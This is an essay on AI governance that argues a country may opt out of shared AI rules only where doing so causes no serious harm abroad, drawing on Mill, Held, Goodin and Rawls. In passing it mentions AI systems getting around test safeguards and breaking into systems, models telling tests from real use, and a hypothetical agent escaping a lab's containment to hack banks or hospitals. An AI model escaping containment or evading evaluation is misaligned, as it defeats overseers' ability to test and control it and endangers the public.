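# Cross-Border Harm as the Test of Which AI Commitments a Country May Opt Out Of

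## Shared AI rules, opt-outs and the question of harm abroad

Countries that agree on common rules for artificial intelligence will not all want every rule. Suppose a group of countries has one code covering police use of AI and the development of the most powerful models, and two members ask for exemptions. One wants its own rule on police face recognition, much as Denmark and Ireland are already exempt from some of the European Union's rules on police biometrics. The other wants to let companies on its territory release their most capable models without the safety tests the code requires.

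The first request looks easier to grant because the cameras are on the country's own streets and mostly scan its own citizens, who can elect somebody to remove them. The second request is harder because a model's effects can reach other countries. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science on which nominees from over 30 countries and international bodies advised, gives an example of what the tests are for. In 2025, several AI companies could not rule out, from tests before release, that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so they released them with extra safeguards. A company that skips the tests gets no such warning, and a resulting epidemic would spread to people in other countries who had no vote on the exemption.

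The externality test is a proposed rule for deciding which AI commitments a country may opt out of. Under it, a commitment may be optional only if opting out does no serious harm to people outside the country.

A country may have an exemption from the code only if the exemption would do no serious harm abroad. No majority at home, however large, can override this condition. Meeting it is not enough to secure the exemption, because the other members may still have reasons to refuse. They may argue, for instance, that the code was a bargain and the country has already received its benefits.

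The test also applies to each exemption separately, so it doesn't rule out every exemption on safety or allow every one on policing. The result for the same commitment can also differ between countries. An exemption from testing frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) does little harm today if nobody in the country can build one, but it could do much more if the country is the United States or China.

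### The terms

A *commitment* is a rule about AI that a group of countries has agreed to keep, or that others ask it to keep. An *opt-out* is an agreed exemption that lets one country stay outside a commitment binding the others. A *hold-out* is a country that stays outside without the others' agreement. In both cases the country does not apply the rule, but the other members can attach conditions or an end date to an opt-out, or ask for something in return. With a hold-out, there is no agreement to contain such terms.

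A *people* means the citizens of one self-governing political community, who consent or refuse as a unit. Political theorists who write about the European Union call a union of several peoples a "demoicracy", from *demoi*, the plural of the Greek word for a people. The members govern together without merging into a single people whose majority could overrule the rest, so an opt-out is a way of respecting a people that did not consent. The need for consent also limits opt-outs, because neighbouring peoples did not consent to the harm an opt-out may cause them.

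A *cross-border externality* is an effect of one country's choice on people elsewhere who had no say in it and receive no compensation. One example would be an AI agent run by a frontier lab breaking into a Barbadian bank. In a public conversation in November 2026, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that the lab would owe compensation in that case. She also agreed that her government should hold a "kill switch" to cut the country off from the lab's models in an emergency. Both answers are reported in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), which carries the UN's news report.

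Mottley's two answers match the two halves of the definition, though both are incomplete. A duty to pay provides compensation, and a kill switch provides some say. But she described the switch as a condition of sale, so it would cut off only what Barbados buys. It would not stop an agent attacking from a server abroad, which needs no Barbadian subscription. Payment can compensate a robbed bank, but it works much less well for a mass death.

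*Interdependence* is the degree to which countries are affected by one another's policies and exchanges. It is broader than externality, because two countries that trade heavily are interdependent even if both wanted every deal and neither has harmed the other. The distinction matters because opt-outs are said to become untenable once interdependence is high, a claim usually attributed to theories of European integration. If that is right, an opt-out could harm nobody abroad and still not survive.

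### What common rules gain and what they cost

Common rules help with two problems that countries handle badly alone. The first is the externality. A government that makes its companies test carefully faces slower releases and annoyed companies at home, while a good part of the benefit goes to foreigners. If each government counts only what its own citizens gain, each will require less testing than all of them together would want.

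The other problem is regulatory arbitrage. Companies move, or threaten to move, to the country with the loosest rules, and stricter countries loosen theirs to keep them. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, warned of something close to this in September 2026, when he told competitors in AI that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety" (Jamaica Gleaner, *UN chief urges global AI cooperation*, 2026).

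Three drawbacks count against this. The most obvious is that it limits sovereignty, since a people may have to live under a rule that it voted against or had no part in writing. Having no part in writing the rules is common in AI. Mottley complained that small states often get no chance to contribute to rules that affect them, and Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never before taken part in any discussion on AI.

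Common rules also reduce experimentation, and on this point the evidence so far supports the doubters. Bengio and Clare's group describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments may lock in measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. A single rule for everyone makes the mistake of acting too early worse. If 30 countries adopt the same useless safeguard, nobody can notice the failure by comparing them with a country that does something different.

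There is not much experience to build a single rule on, either. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management in AI was still voluntary in early 2026, with a few jurisdictions beginning to turn some practices into law. They also found that testing before release had become harder to do reliably, because models more often tell a test from real use. A country that wants out of today's testing rule might have a point about the test. (It would have a better one if it offered a different test.)

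The last drawback of a shared rule is that it can fit local conditions poorly. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%, according to the same review. A brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI, published the day before Mottley and Guterres spoke, warned that models perform far worse and can be less safe in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles. A model that passes a safety test in English may still be unsafe in a creole, and speakers of that creole are best placed to find out.

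The externality test is one way to weigh the gains against these costs. If an exemption would seriously harm outsiders, the gain from a common rule takes priority over the costs. Otherwise, sovereignty, experimentation and local fit are enough to let a country opt out. A common rule might still be convenient for companies, which would rather comply with one code than with thirty, but under the test that convenience is a reason for a country to join and does not justify forcing it to.

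Regulatory arbitrage fits this scheme less well. If a country's loose rule draws companies away from its neighbours, and the neighbours then loosen their own rules, it is unclear whether the country has harmed them or only competed with them. If such competition counts as harm, hardly any rule with economic consequences can be optional, but if it never counts, a country could undermine everyone else's safeguards without technically harming anybody.

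### The dispute in November 2026

Governments have not agreed on which AI commitments a country may opt out of, but more of their leaders are raising concerns about AI. During the high-level week of the UN General Assembly in 2026, 135 leaders did so, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Differences between governments were clear at two summits held four days apart in November.

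The first was the meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, where Donald Trump said on 19 November that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" and would not allow anything that stifled the technology. In the same speech he called AI "almost completely good" but said it had bad elements that needed to be managed very carefully, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). He did not name a specific rule he wanted withdrawn, at least in the excerpts on which IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) is based.

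Xi Jinping called for China and the United States to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, summarised in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The account does not describe any specific safety mechanism that Trump and Xi agreed on. They had differed in the same way at the White House on 24 September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

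The American position on common rules is mixed. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said after the trip that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that competition between the two countries had nothing to do with this. Bessent also argued that America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. Both remarks appear in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. Days before Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department had issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries.

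The US government therefore treats AI as having effects abroad. It accepts one narrow commitment where the harm would plainly fall on others, polices what happens in other countries' data centres, and defends its freedom from wider rules partly on the ground that fast American AI development protects everyone. The externality test has to be able to weigh that last argument, because it is about effects abroad. The complaint that rules would stifle American innovation, however, is about a disadvantage to the country that wants to opt out, and under the test this does not excuse serious harm to others.

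The second meeting was the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, the capital of Barbados, on 23 November. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), Guterres asked the UN's member states to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. His list included shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot yet do these things. "Solutions must be as borderless as the risks we face", he said. Yet *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), a Chinese-language dispatch, reported that he also said no single model exists for how countries should handle AI risks. So he wanted common minimum rules, with room for national differences beyond them. The externality test tries to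 settle how demanding those minimum rules should be.

Mottley's remarks also pointed in both directions. She wanted each country to get the chance to build, test and use AI "on its own terms", and she passed on the participants' appeal for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The two are largely compatible when a country uses AI, since it can decide how its schools or courts use a model without loosening anyone's control over it. They could conflict when a country builds a frontier model, because doing so wholly on its own terms means deciding for everybody else as well.

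The summit's document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, dealt largely with capacity. Xinhua summarises it as a plea to governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the Global South's ability to build and manage AI. Capacity matters for opt-outs because a country without evaluators may fail to keep a testing commitment it fully supports, and treating that country as a hold-out would be a mistake.

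A more exact list of common demands is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Alexander Stubb issued with Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, on 21 September. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said that the Bridgetown summit had heeded it, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. The signatories make three demands:

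1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by qualified outsiders who get enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and see that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when models cross set thresholds of capability.

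The text does not mention exemptions. The first demand is the commitment that the second country in the opening example wants to escape. The signatories justify it by pointing to AI systems that had recently got around test safeguards and broken into real-world systems. The second demand is less clear-cut, because a country that keeps its incidents to itself deprives others of a useful warning, and people may reasonably disagree on whether that is a harm or only a failure to help.

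Leaders and ministers from 20 countries signed the appeal, as did the President of the European Commission. The published list includes neither the United States nor China. Denmark and Ireland both signed. They are the two EU members exempt from some of the common rules on police biometrics, so their support for common control of frontier models fits the pattern the externality test recommends. This is weak evidence, because the appeal is not binding and both exemptions have causes that predate AI, but it does show that a government can hold both positions.

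### The order of the work

Applying the test means answering four questions in order. The first is which effects abroad count. A hacked bank surely does, while lost business and withheld warnings are open to argument. The second and third are how much harm is too much and how likely it must be. The test depends heavily on the word "serious" here, because almost any policy has some effect on somebody abroad. The fourth is whether an exemption that passes the first three would last. A country with no frontier developer today could attract one because it is exempt, and its neighbours could find the exemption intolerable for reasons unrelated to harm.

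The fourth question arises when a country stays out of a commitment that, under the test, should not be optional. One answer, which Emmanuel Macron offered in a video message to Bridgetown, is to make access to markets conditional on agreement to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. That might sway a small country or a single company, but it seems less likely to sway the United States and China, on which a frontier agreement most depends. Krasodomski (2026) makes the same point in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, arguing that Britain's coming G20 presidency gives it a chance to lead a push for guardrails against losing control of AI, but that it needs both countries on board.

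## Why harm to others limits a people's right to choose

Under the externality test, foreign governments may refuse an exemption that a country's own voters want. Democracies don't normally give foreigners that power, so the test needs an argument behind it. The usual one has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A people may govern what concerns only itself.
2. Its authority to govern comes from the consent of its members.
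3. People outside the country have given no such consent.
4. So the people has no authority to impose serious harm on them.

The argument's conclusion covers only serious harm, but its premises, taken literally, deny a people the authority to affect anyone who hasn't consented. No central bank could then raise interest rates, since that changes what foreigners pay to borrow. The argument therefore needs another premise, that only serious harm requires the consent of those affected.

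The fact that a people lacks the authority to do something does not give its neighbours the authority to stop it by force. Refusing an opt-out does not require that authority, because the neighbours only have to withhold their agreement. Acting against a country that holds out needs a further justification.

The philosopher Will Kymlicka argues that democracy works best inside nations, which is a reason for peoples to govern AI themselves rather than leave it to a world electorate. As Brock (2011) explains in *Global Governance*, he thinks voters make sacrifices for strangers only if they see them as "one of us" and trust them to return the favour, and that they can hardly deliberate without a common language. Members of Greenpeace, for example, will give things up for the environment anywhere in the world, but not necessarily for a distant minority that wants to fish or log. Brock doubts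 that democracy needs this much shared identity, and she argues that international bodies can be accountable to people in ways other than elections. Kymlicka also accepts that security and environmental problems need international institutions, so even on his view a people's authority over its own affairs doesn't extend to everything it is able to do.

The premises about consent rest on the fact that a vote shows what the voters want, but not whether they were the right people to ask. Arrhenius states in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* that a democratic method makes a decision democratic only if the right group used it. According to the political theorist David Held, in *Democracy and Globalization* (1997), elections give a government authority only while everybody agrees on who belongs to the relevant community, and there is no such agreement for nuclear power or an epidemic.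 If 90% of a country's voters approve an exemption from testing frontier models, the result does not establish what neighbouring countries are obliged to accept.

### Mill's harm principle, for persons and for peoples

The classic source for the premise about harm is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may use force against an adult only "to prevent harm to others", never just for the adult's own good. In his example, nobody should be punished just for being drunk, but a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty. Mill did not think that harm always justifies interference. Someone who wins a job in an open competition makes the other applicants worse off, but Mill thought society should not interfere.

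Mill wrote that the individual is "sovereign" over body and mind. That word usually describes states, so it is tempting to apply his harm principle to them too. If we replace "person" with "people" and "society" with "the group of countries that share a code", the principle becomes very similar to the externality test.

Mill himself applied the harm principle to a whole community. The Mormons of his day had settled in Utah and practised polygamy, which he thought unjust to women. Some of his contemporaries wanted to send an expedition to end it, but Mill objected. He argued that the settlers could live under whatever laws they liked, provided that they "commit no aggression on other nations" and let anyone who was unhappy leave. He added that outsiders should not intervene when the people who suffered under the law had not asked for help, and that scandal among people thousands of miles away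 did not justify intervention.

The externality test includes only Mill's condition about aggression. His conditions about the right to leave and calls for help both protect people inside the community. Mill evidently thought a community had to meet more than one condition before outsiders were obliged not to interfere.

A people also differs from an individual in that a majority can choose a risk and other people may suffer the result, whereas a man who drinks himself to death suffers from his own choice. International law has a rule against causing significant harm abroad, but no court is accepted by all peoples, so the country that wants an exemption and the countries that fear it will often each be judging their own case. The country that wants the exemption has a motive to find the effects small, and a commercial rival has a motive to find them large.

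Mill also excluded children and what he called backward societies from his principle. The second exclusion covered India, which his employer, the East India Company, had ruled until the year before the book appeared. The externality test applies to peoples, so it has to drop that exclusion, or it would deny self-government to many of the countries that already have the least say in rules on AI.

Held (2003), in *Cosmopolitanism*, defended the harm premise without relying on Mill. He asked which principles people could accept if they reasoned from a standpoint that gave no person, group or country special standing. From that standpoint, people cannot justify a principle by saying that it serves their own country, because everyone else has a country too. Held did not think this reasoning could prove a complete set of principles, but he thought it could support one that forbids serious harm.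 This seems right, and it also explains why the premise covers only serious harm. A government that insisted on a veto over every minor effect from abroad would have to grant everyone else the same veto, and could then hardly govern.

### Votes for everyone affected

Instead of being protected from harm, outsiders could be given a vote. Under the *all-affected principle*, everyone whom a decision significantly affects should have a say in making it. The idea goes back to a maxim of Roman law, and Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its present appeal to the intuition that people want a say in whatever significantly affects their lives. Fung and Gray note, in introducing a collection of essays on the principle, that many theories of democracy start from a fixed set of citizens in a fixed territory. Under the all-affected principle, who gets a say depends instead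 on whom each decision affects. A standard example is the inhabitants of low-lying islands, who are affected by the greenhouse gas policies of the large industrial countries but have no vote on them.

In his 2007 article *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, Robert Goodin showed how far the principle goes when applied strictly. Koenig-Archibugi (2016) reconstructs the steps of his argument in *How to diagnose democratic deficits in global politics*, and an AI case makes them easy to follow. Suppose a government is deciding whether companies may publish the full workings of their most capable models, so that anyone can download and alter them.

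The principle has to give a say to everyone whom any possible outcome of a decision would affect. If it covered only the people affected by the actual outcome, nobody could know who should have decided until the decision had been made, which is absurd. For example, foreigners would have a claim to take part if the government decided in favour of publication, but not if it decided against, because then hardly anyone abroad would notice a change.

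The same problem applies to the agenda. A government could keep foreigners out of the decision by never putting publication to a vote, but the choice not to discuss it also affects them. So the principle has to cover every outcome of every agenda the government might have had. Goodin concluded that there were good grounds, at least in principle, to give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere". The only restriction he found convincing was to include only people whom a decision would *probably* affect, and he thought the electorate would still be enormous.

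Some theorists treat this as a reason to drop the principle. Nancy Fraser proposed including only people who are jointly subject to a governance structure that sets the ground rules for their dealings. But if being subject means having a legal duty to obey, her proposal fails in the cases that matter for opt-outs. For example, an AI agent running on a server abroad might rob a Barbadian woman's bank. She has no duty to obey the laws of the country that exempted the agent's developer, so she would get no say in the exemption.

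Koenig-Archibugi keeps Goodin's principle and shrinks the electorate by another route. Earlier decisions restrict what later decision-makers can do, and a body with few options can affect few people. The officials who carry out an aid project with a fixed budget in one district can't do much to anyone outside it, so only the people of the district need a strong say. (Taxpayers abroad also lose if the money goes to waste, but each has less at stake.)

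An opt-out leaves less room for harm to foreigners when it names the specific practice it covers. An exemption "from the code" leaves the country free to do anything the code forbids, and a great many foreigners could object to that. If the exemption explicitly covers only police cameras on public streets, the country has far fewer ways to harm them.

Since a world vote on everything is impractical, Goodin suggested an international body that would hear appeals from people affected by states in which they have no vote. Failing that, international law could require states to compensate them. The externality test is similar, because a country can answer an objection by giving the people affected a say or by compensating them.

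The test also avoids most of the trouble with deciding who gets a vote, because it restricts what a people may decide without enlarging the group that decides. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, draws a related distinction between the range of people who get a vote and the scope of what they may vote on. He argues that in an ideal world the range could be unlimited, but the logic of democracy itself would still limit the scope. A rule against exporting serious harm also limits the scope, though it isn't necessarily one of the limits he has in mind. A country's citizens would still decide its AI policy, but they could not choose options that seriously harm people in other countries.

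### Held's three tests, applied to incident reports

Held wanted a way to assign issues to levels of government without consulting the whole world on each one. His book *Democracy and the Global Order* (1995) gives three tests. *Extensiveness* is the range of people, within and across borders, whom a problem significantly affects. *Intensity* is how strongly it affects them. *Comparative efficiency* is whether a higher level of government is needed, or whether a lower one could achieve the same goal adequately. An issue belongs with an international body if it affects people in many countries, affects them strongly, and national governments cannot manage it separately.

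The appeal that Finland and Norway issued in September 2026 includes a proposed rule that governments should share reports of serious AI safety incidents. One such incident would be an AI agent escaping a laboratory's test environment through a flaw in containment software that laboratories in a dozen countries use.

The flaw's wide reach is a strong argument for a common rule. The flaw concerns every country that has a laboratory running the software, or a bank or hospital that the next agent could reach.

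The answer is more mixed for intensity. An escape of this kind could do great damage, but most AI failures are far less serious. If a chatbot invents a refund policy, it harms the shop's customers but no one abroad. The rule therefore needs a severity threshold, and reports of incidents below it can stay within the country.

Under the comparative efficiency test, collecting reports and warning other countries should be treated as separate parts of the rule. A national regulator is probably the best body to collect reports, since it knows the companies, reads their language and can demand documents. It has less reason to warn the rest of the world, since most of the benefit, as with testing, goes to foreigners. Held (2003) calls this an "incentive gap", in which many states will leave the work to others because no body above them ensures that global public goods are supplied. Together, the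 three tests therefore support national collection with a common duty to pass on the serious cases.

Held's tests are about where to make a rule. They don't show whether a country could opt out of the duty to warn, because they don't determine whether withholding a warning counts as harm. Some rules are worth making internationally even though countries may opt out of them.

Held put policing, along with housing and sanitation, among the matters that suit a city, region or state, and world health and the environment among those that need wider institutions. By that list, the country that wants its own rule on face recognition in police cameras should have it.

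### Lord's standard for opt-outs in Europe

The European Union has already faced this question because it has many opt-outs. Political scientists use the term *differentiated integration* when shared rules bind some members and not others. In 2015 Christopher Lord proposed judging these arrangements by how far they improve the way countries manage externalities. People who disagree about whether Europe should pursue liberty, equality or national independence can still use this standard, since unmanaged harm from neighboring countries is bad for all three.

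Lord's justification starts from a government's duty to secure democracy, freedom and justice for its own citizens. It can't do so if a neighboring country is free to undo its work. Even a government that thinks it owes foreigners nothing therefore has a reason to accept limits on opt-outs, including its own.

In a later work, *Autonomy or Domination*, Lord (2021) asked which opt-outs the standard would allow. He says much depends on the kind of good countries are trying to produce together. A *club good* is one that members can stop others from using. For example, a country that doesn't want to pay for a shared computing centre doesn't get to use it, and the others lose little. Lord thinks countries should often be free to form the groups they choose for club goods.

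Nobody can be shut out of a public good or a common resource. If a group of countries prevents an AI-assisted epidemic, a country that contributed nothing is just as safe. That country can also ruin the good for everybody by letting an epidemic start. Common resources also wear out with use, as a public set of safety questions might if developers keep training their models on it. Lord argues that, for both kinds of good, governments may need to limit opt-outs to meet their obligations to their own publics. The aim is to give each democracy as much autonomy as is compatible with the same autonomy for all.

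His standard, unlike the externality test, also covers harm that the countries going ahead do to a country that stays out. Suppose the members of an AI testing scheme close their markets to untested models, and a poor country stays outside because it has no evaluators. The members have then harmed that country, but the externality test counts only the effects of its opt-out on them. European voters seem to care about harm to outsiders. In a survey experiment reported in *Fairness for Outsiders*, Heermann found that people supported differentiated integration less when it harmed the countries outside.

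Lord's appeal to self-interest works best for countries that can't protect themselves alone, such as Denmark, which needs its neighbours to behave responsibly. A government in Washington or Beijing might believe that its own laboratories and intelligence services protect its citizens better than any agreement would. It could be wrong, but the argument gives it no reason to limit its freedom unless it accepts that it needs other countries. For such a country, the case for limiting its freedom has to rest on what it owes to people abroad.

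### Harm that stays at home

The weakest premise is that a people's authority comes from the consent of its members. Some members will have voted against whatever the people decides. Mill made the same point when he wrote that what people call self-government is really the government "of each by all the rest".

An opt-out can let more people live under rules they consent to. Suppose three countries with 100 voters each are considering a common rule that restricts police face recognition. In two of them, 80 voters want the rule and 20 don't. In the third, 30 want it and 70 don't. If the rule applies everywhere, 190 people get what they voted for and 110 don't. If the third country opts out, 230 do and 70 don't, so by this count the opt-out is a clear improvement.

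But 30 people in the third country have lost a protection they would otherwise have had. If they are a cross-section of the public, they have only lost a vote, which happens to everyone at times. It's much worse if they are the ethnic minority whose faces the system most often mistakes for those of suspects. Then the voters who want the cameras aren't the ones the police will stop by mistake, and the country's consent amounts to one group accepting a risk on behalf of another.

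Automated systems have already injured people in this way. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) describes two cases. In Australia, the government had to cancel 400,000 debts that it had wrongly told people to repay under Robodebt, a scheme meant to detect mistaken social security payments. In the Netherlands, an algorithm pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty by mistakenly making them return child benefits. The country's data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax office had used applicants' nationality in a discriminatory way. Hardly any of the harm crossed either country's borders, so under the externality test both countries could have opted out of a common rule on automated welfare decisions.

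One reply is that members of a people consent to the procedure, not to each result. Someone who loses today's vote may win tomorrow's, and can help remove a government that does badly. This is a good reply to people who lose only some of the time, but it doesn't help a group small enough to lose every time. The Dutch government did resign over the benefits scandal in January 2021, but the prime minister's party came first again in the election two months later.

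Mill's answer was that people must be free to leave. That freedom may have helped a settler in Utah, but a family that can't repay its child benefits probably can't afford to emigrate, and another country would also have to let it in.

Resident foreigners have even less protection. They generally can't vote in national elections because they aren't citizens, and the externality test doesn't cover them because it protects only people outside the country. A government could have its citizens' full consent and cause no harm abroad, yet still build a system for screening migrants that seriously harms everyone it screens.

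### Persons or peoples

Cosmopolitans, who hold that every person matters equally wherever they live, take such cases to show that the test sets the limit in the wrong place. Held formulates their shared starting point as the claim that individuals are the units of moral concern. On this view, states matter for what they do for individuals. Charles Beitz argued against the analogy between states and persons in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). A person has a claim to be left alone because she has a life of her own to lead, but a state has no life apart from those of the people in it, so its claim depends on how justly it treats them.

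Simon Caney argued in *Justice Beyond Borders* (2005) that the usual reasons for giving citizens rights apply to everyone. Those reasons are that people can suffer and have aims they want to pursue, which is true whatever their citizenship. It is therefore odd for a test to forbid an exemption that ruins a thousand foreigners but permit one that ruins a thousand citizens.

John Rawls resisted this conclusion in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He imagined representatives of peoples, instead of individuals, choosing principles for international life without knowing the size or strength of their own people. He thought they would agree to respect one another's independence and to tolerate "decent" societies that are not liberal democracies. A decent people does not attack others, has a legal system guided by some idea of the common good, consults its different groups before making decisions, and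 honours basic human rights. Insisting that such a people become liberal would deny it respect, and Rawls feared that this contempt would harm relations with it and discourage it from reforming itself.

Caney replied that the same problem arises with the representatives. A decent people's representative will speak for the view that dominates there, and a dissident has no representative of her own. Consultation lets her be heard but gives her no vote, let alone a veto. This reply is strong because it raises the objection about consent again. But Rawls was right about the consequences of the alternative. Governments disagree about justice in nearly every area of policy, so if outsiders could refuse an exemption whenever they thought a domestic choice unjust, hardly any commitment would be optional.

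### A floor of human rights

The two sides are closer on opt-outs than this suggests, because Rawls also thought that human rights limit what a people may do at home. Held and Maffettone, in *Moral Cosmopolitanism and Democratic Values*, find that theorists of global politics share a deep commitment to basic human rights, without similar agreement on distributive justice or legitimacy. Holding every country to basic human rights, whatever the effects abroad, therefore doesn't require settling the argument between Rawls and Caney.

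Countries have usually accepted the human rights floor themselves, rather than having outsiders impose it. More than 170 states have joined each of the two human rights Covenants that the UN adopted in 1966, so a country that asks for an exemption from an AI rule has usually already promised not to go below those standards. Denmark and Ireland, for example, have exemptions on police biometrics, but the European Convention on Human Rights still binds them both.

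It is harder to say how high the floor should be. Rawls's short list covers life, including the means of subsistence; freedom from slavery and some liberty of conscience; personal property; and a rule that the law treat similar cases alike. The Covenant on Civil and Political Rights goes further and protects privacy. An exemption for face recognition might satisfy Rawls's list but violate the Covenant, depending on how the police use the cameras. A benefits system that treats two otherwise identical applicants differently because of their nationality would be hard to justify under either.

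A workable compromise is to hold every country to the short list and to any further rights it has accepted by treaty. This allows fewer opt-outs than the externality test alone, but far more than requiring every domestic choice to be just.

A country may therefore opt out of a commitment only if the commitment passes the externality test and the exemption keeps the country above the floor. The first requirement may need an exception for a commitment that would seriously harm the country that has to keep it, such as a safety rule that cut a poor country's clinics off from the only diagnostic tool they could afford. In such cases, it is usually better to change the rule for everyone in that position.

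The two conditions call for different evidence. A government that objects because an exemption would harm its own citizens can speak for them. If it objects that the exemption would violate rights inside the other country, it is speaking for another government's citizens, and its concern may be a cover for commercial rivalry. Mill's condition about a call for help is useful in this second case. Complaints from the people affected, and findings by their own country's courts and regulators, should carry more weight than a foreign government's opinion of how that country treats them. A lack of complaints is weaker evidence that rights are being respected, because the people treated worst may be the least free to complain.

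## Step one: decide which effects abroad count

Almost any exemption from an AI rule affects somebody abroad. If a country lets its schools replace textbooks with an AI tutor, a foreign publisher loses a contract, a neighbouring country's education ministry feels it has to follow, and some parents there are appalled. None of them had a say or will be compensated, so all three effects fit the definition of a cross-border externality. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution*, recommended matching the scope of AI regulation to the reach of its externalities. That's sensible advice, but if all three effects counted, the scope would almost always be the whole world.

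The test therefore needs a rule for which effects abroad count. The rule excludes some effects regardless of their size, and those it includes may still be too small or too unlikely to matter.

### Injury and the risk of injury

Direct injury is the easiest case. Suppose a company in the exempt country releases an AI agent without the tests the code requires, and the agent shuts down a foreign hospital's appointments system, so patients miss their chemotherapy. This harm counts even though nobody intended it. *Dignified Morality* (Clayton and Stemplowska, 2014) describes how the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin sorted harms by how they come about. In his scheme, people may not deliberately harm others by taking or using their bodies or property. They must also limit the harm they do as a side effect, such as the missed chemotherapy, and put right any they cause. But they may harm others by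 winning a competition.

It is harder to decide whether an effect counts when a criminal directly causes the harm. Suppose a company publishes a model that the code would have kept closed, and a gang in a third country uses it to attack the hospital. If the rule existed to keep such tools away from gangs, the injury should count even though the exempting country can blame the gang, because the exemption made that injury more likely. The gang also uses email, but nobody thinks a country that allows email has harmed the hospital, because one country's email law adds next to nothing to what the gang can do.

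Suppose a laboratory tests hacking agents on machines connected to the internet, with no containment, and for two years nothing gets out. Neighbouring countries are unharmed, but the risk they faced should still count. One reason is that governments ask for exemptions in advance, before anyone has been harmed by them, so every request would pass if only actual harm counted. There is also a moral reason. *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (Keating, 2018) describes a view on which the moral questions about risk concern the terms on which some people may impose it on others. On that view, the neighbouring countries have a complaint for as long as the laboratory runs its tests, even if nothing ever gets out.

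Since nearly everything carries some risk, anyone who objects to an exemption should have to describe, step by step, how it would lead to an injury. "The agent reaches the internet, finds an unpatched hospital server and locks it" would qualify, but "AI is dangerous" is too general. Step two covers how likely those events are.

### Lost business

Suppose the code requires a human translator to sign off on every AI translation of a commercial contract. One country gets an exemption, its companies drop the sign-off, and the price of a translation falls from €100 to €60 with no loss of quality. A translator abroad who used to charge €100 now has to charge €60.

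She loses €40 on each job, and her customer gains €40. Economists call this a *pecuniary externality*, because it reaches her only through prices. The hospital case is different, because the patients lose their treatment and nobody else gets it. In a well-functioning market, pecuniary losses cancel out against gains elsewhere, so they are no reason to think that the world as a whole is worse off. (The economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that the cancelling is inexact when information is imperfect or some markets are missing, as they usually are. This is a good reason to help the translator, but it applies to so much of trade that it can't be a reason to give her government a veto.)

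Dworkin would permit such losses because nobody can pursue a career or a project without affecting what others can achieve. He even thought that if a snake has bitten two hikers and there is one vial of antidote, the hiker who gets to it first may drink it and leave the other to die. Clayton and Stemplowska object that this leaves a lot to luck, since she may have won the race because her rich parents bought her better running shoes. Countries that lead in AI often owe part of their lead to luck too, such as having cheap electricity. This objection supports sharing the gains, but it doesn't show that the losing country had a right to the customers.

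Lost business therefore doesn't count, even when the losses are very large. The translator's government can still retrain her or, before it signs the code, bargain for a fund to help people like her. If the exempt companies charge less because they skip a test that protects foreigners, the risk to those foreigners counts, but the lost sales still don't. Competitors' complaints are worth reading because competitors may well be the first to notice a skipped test.

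### When a race is more than rivalry

A loose rule in one country can also make a strict rule in another more expensive to keep. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) argue that competition over AI forces governments and companies to trade off the risk of regulatory arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation, in which rules diverge so much that companies must build a separate product for each market.

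In a summary of the article, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe regulation as a game played in sequence. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government tolerates it or enforces harder, perhaps by extending its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. Finally, companies may leave the market, as Google left China rather than comply with its censorship laws. When many governments play at once, they also compete for investment. The three scholars read Donald Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI, which turned away from Biden-era safety measures, as a signal to companies that the United States would regulate lightly. The order also meant that any country that wanted to keep stricter rules had more to lose.

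The pressure on those countries doesn't show that the order harmed them, because strict rules also put pressure on other countries. When the European Union required phones to use USB-C chargers, Apple switched worldwide, though nobody outside the EU had voted on the rule. If pressure alone counted as harm, the EU would have needed the consent of iPhone owners worldwide to regulate chargers in its own market.

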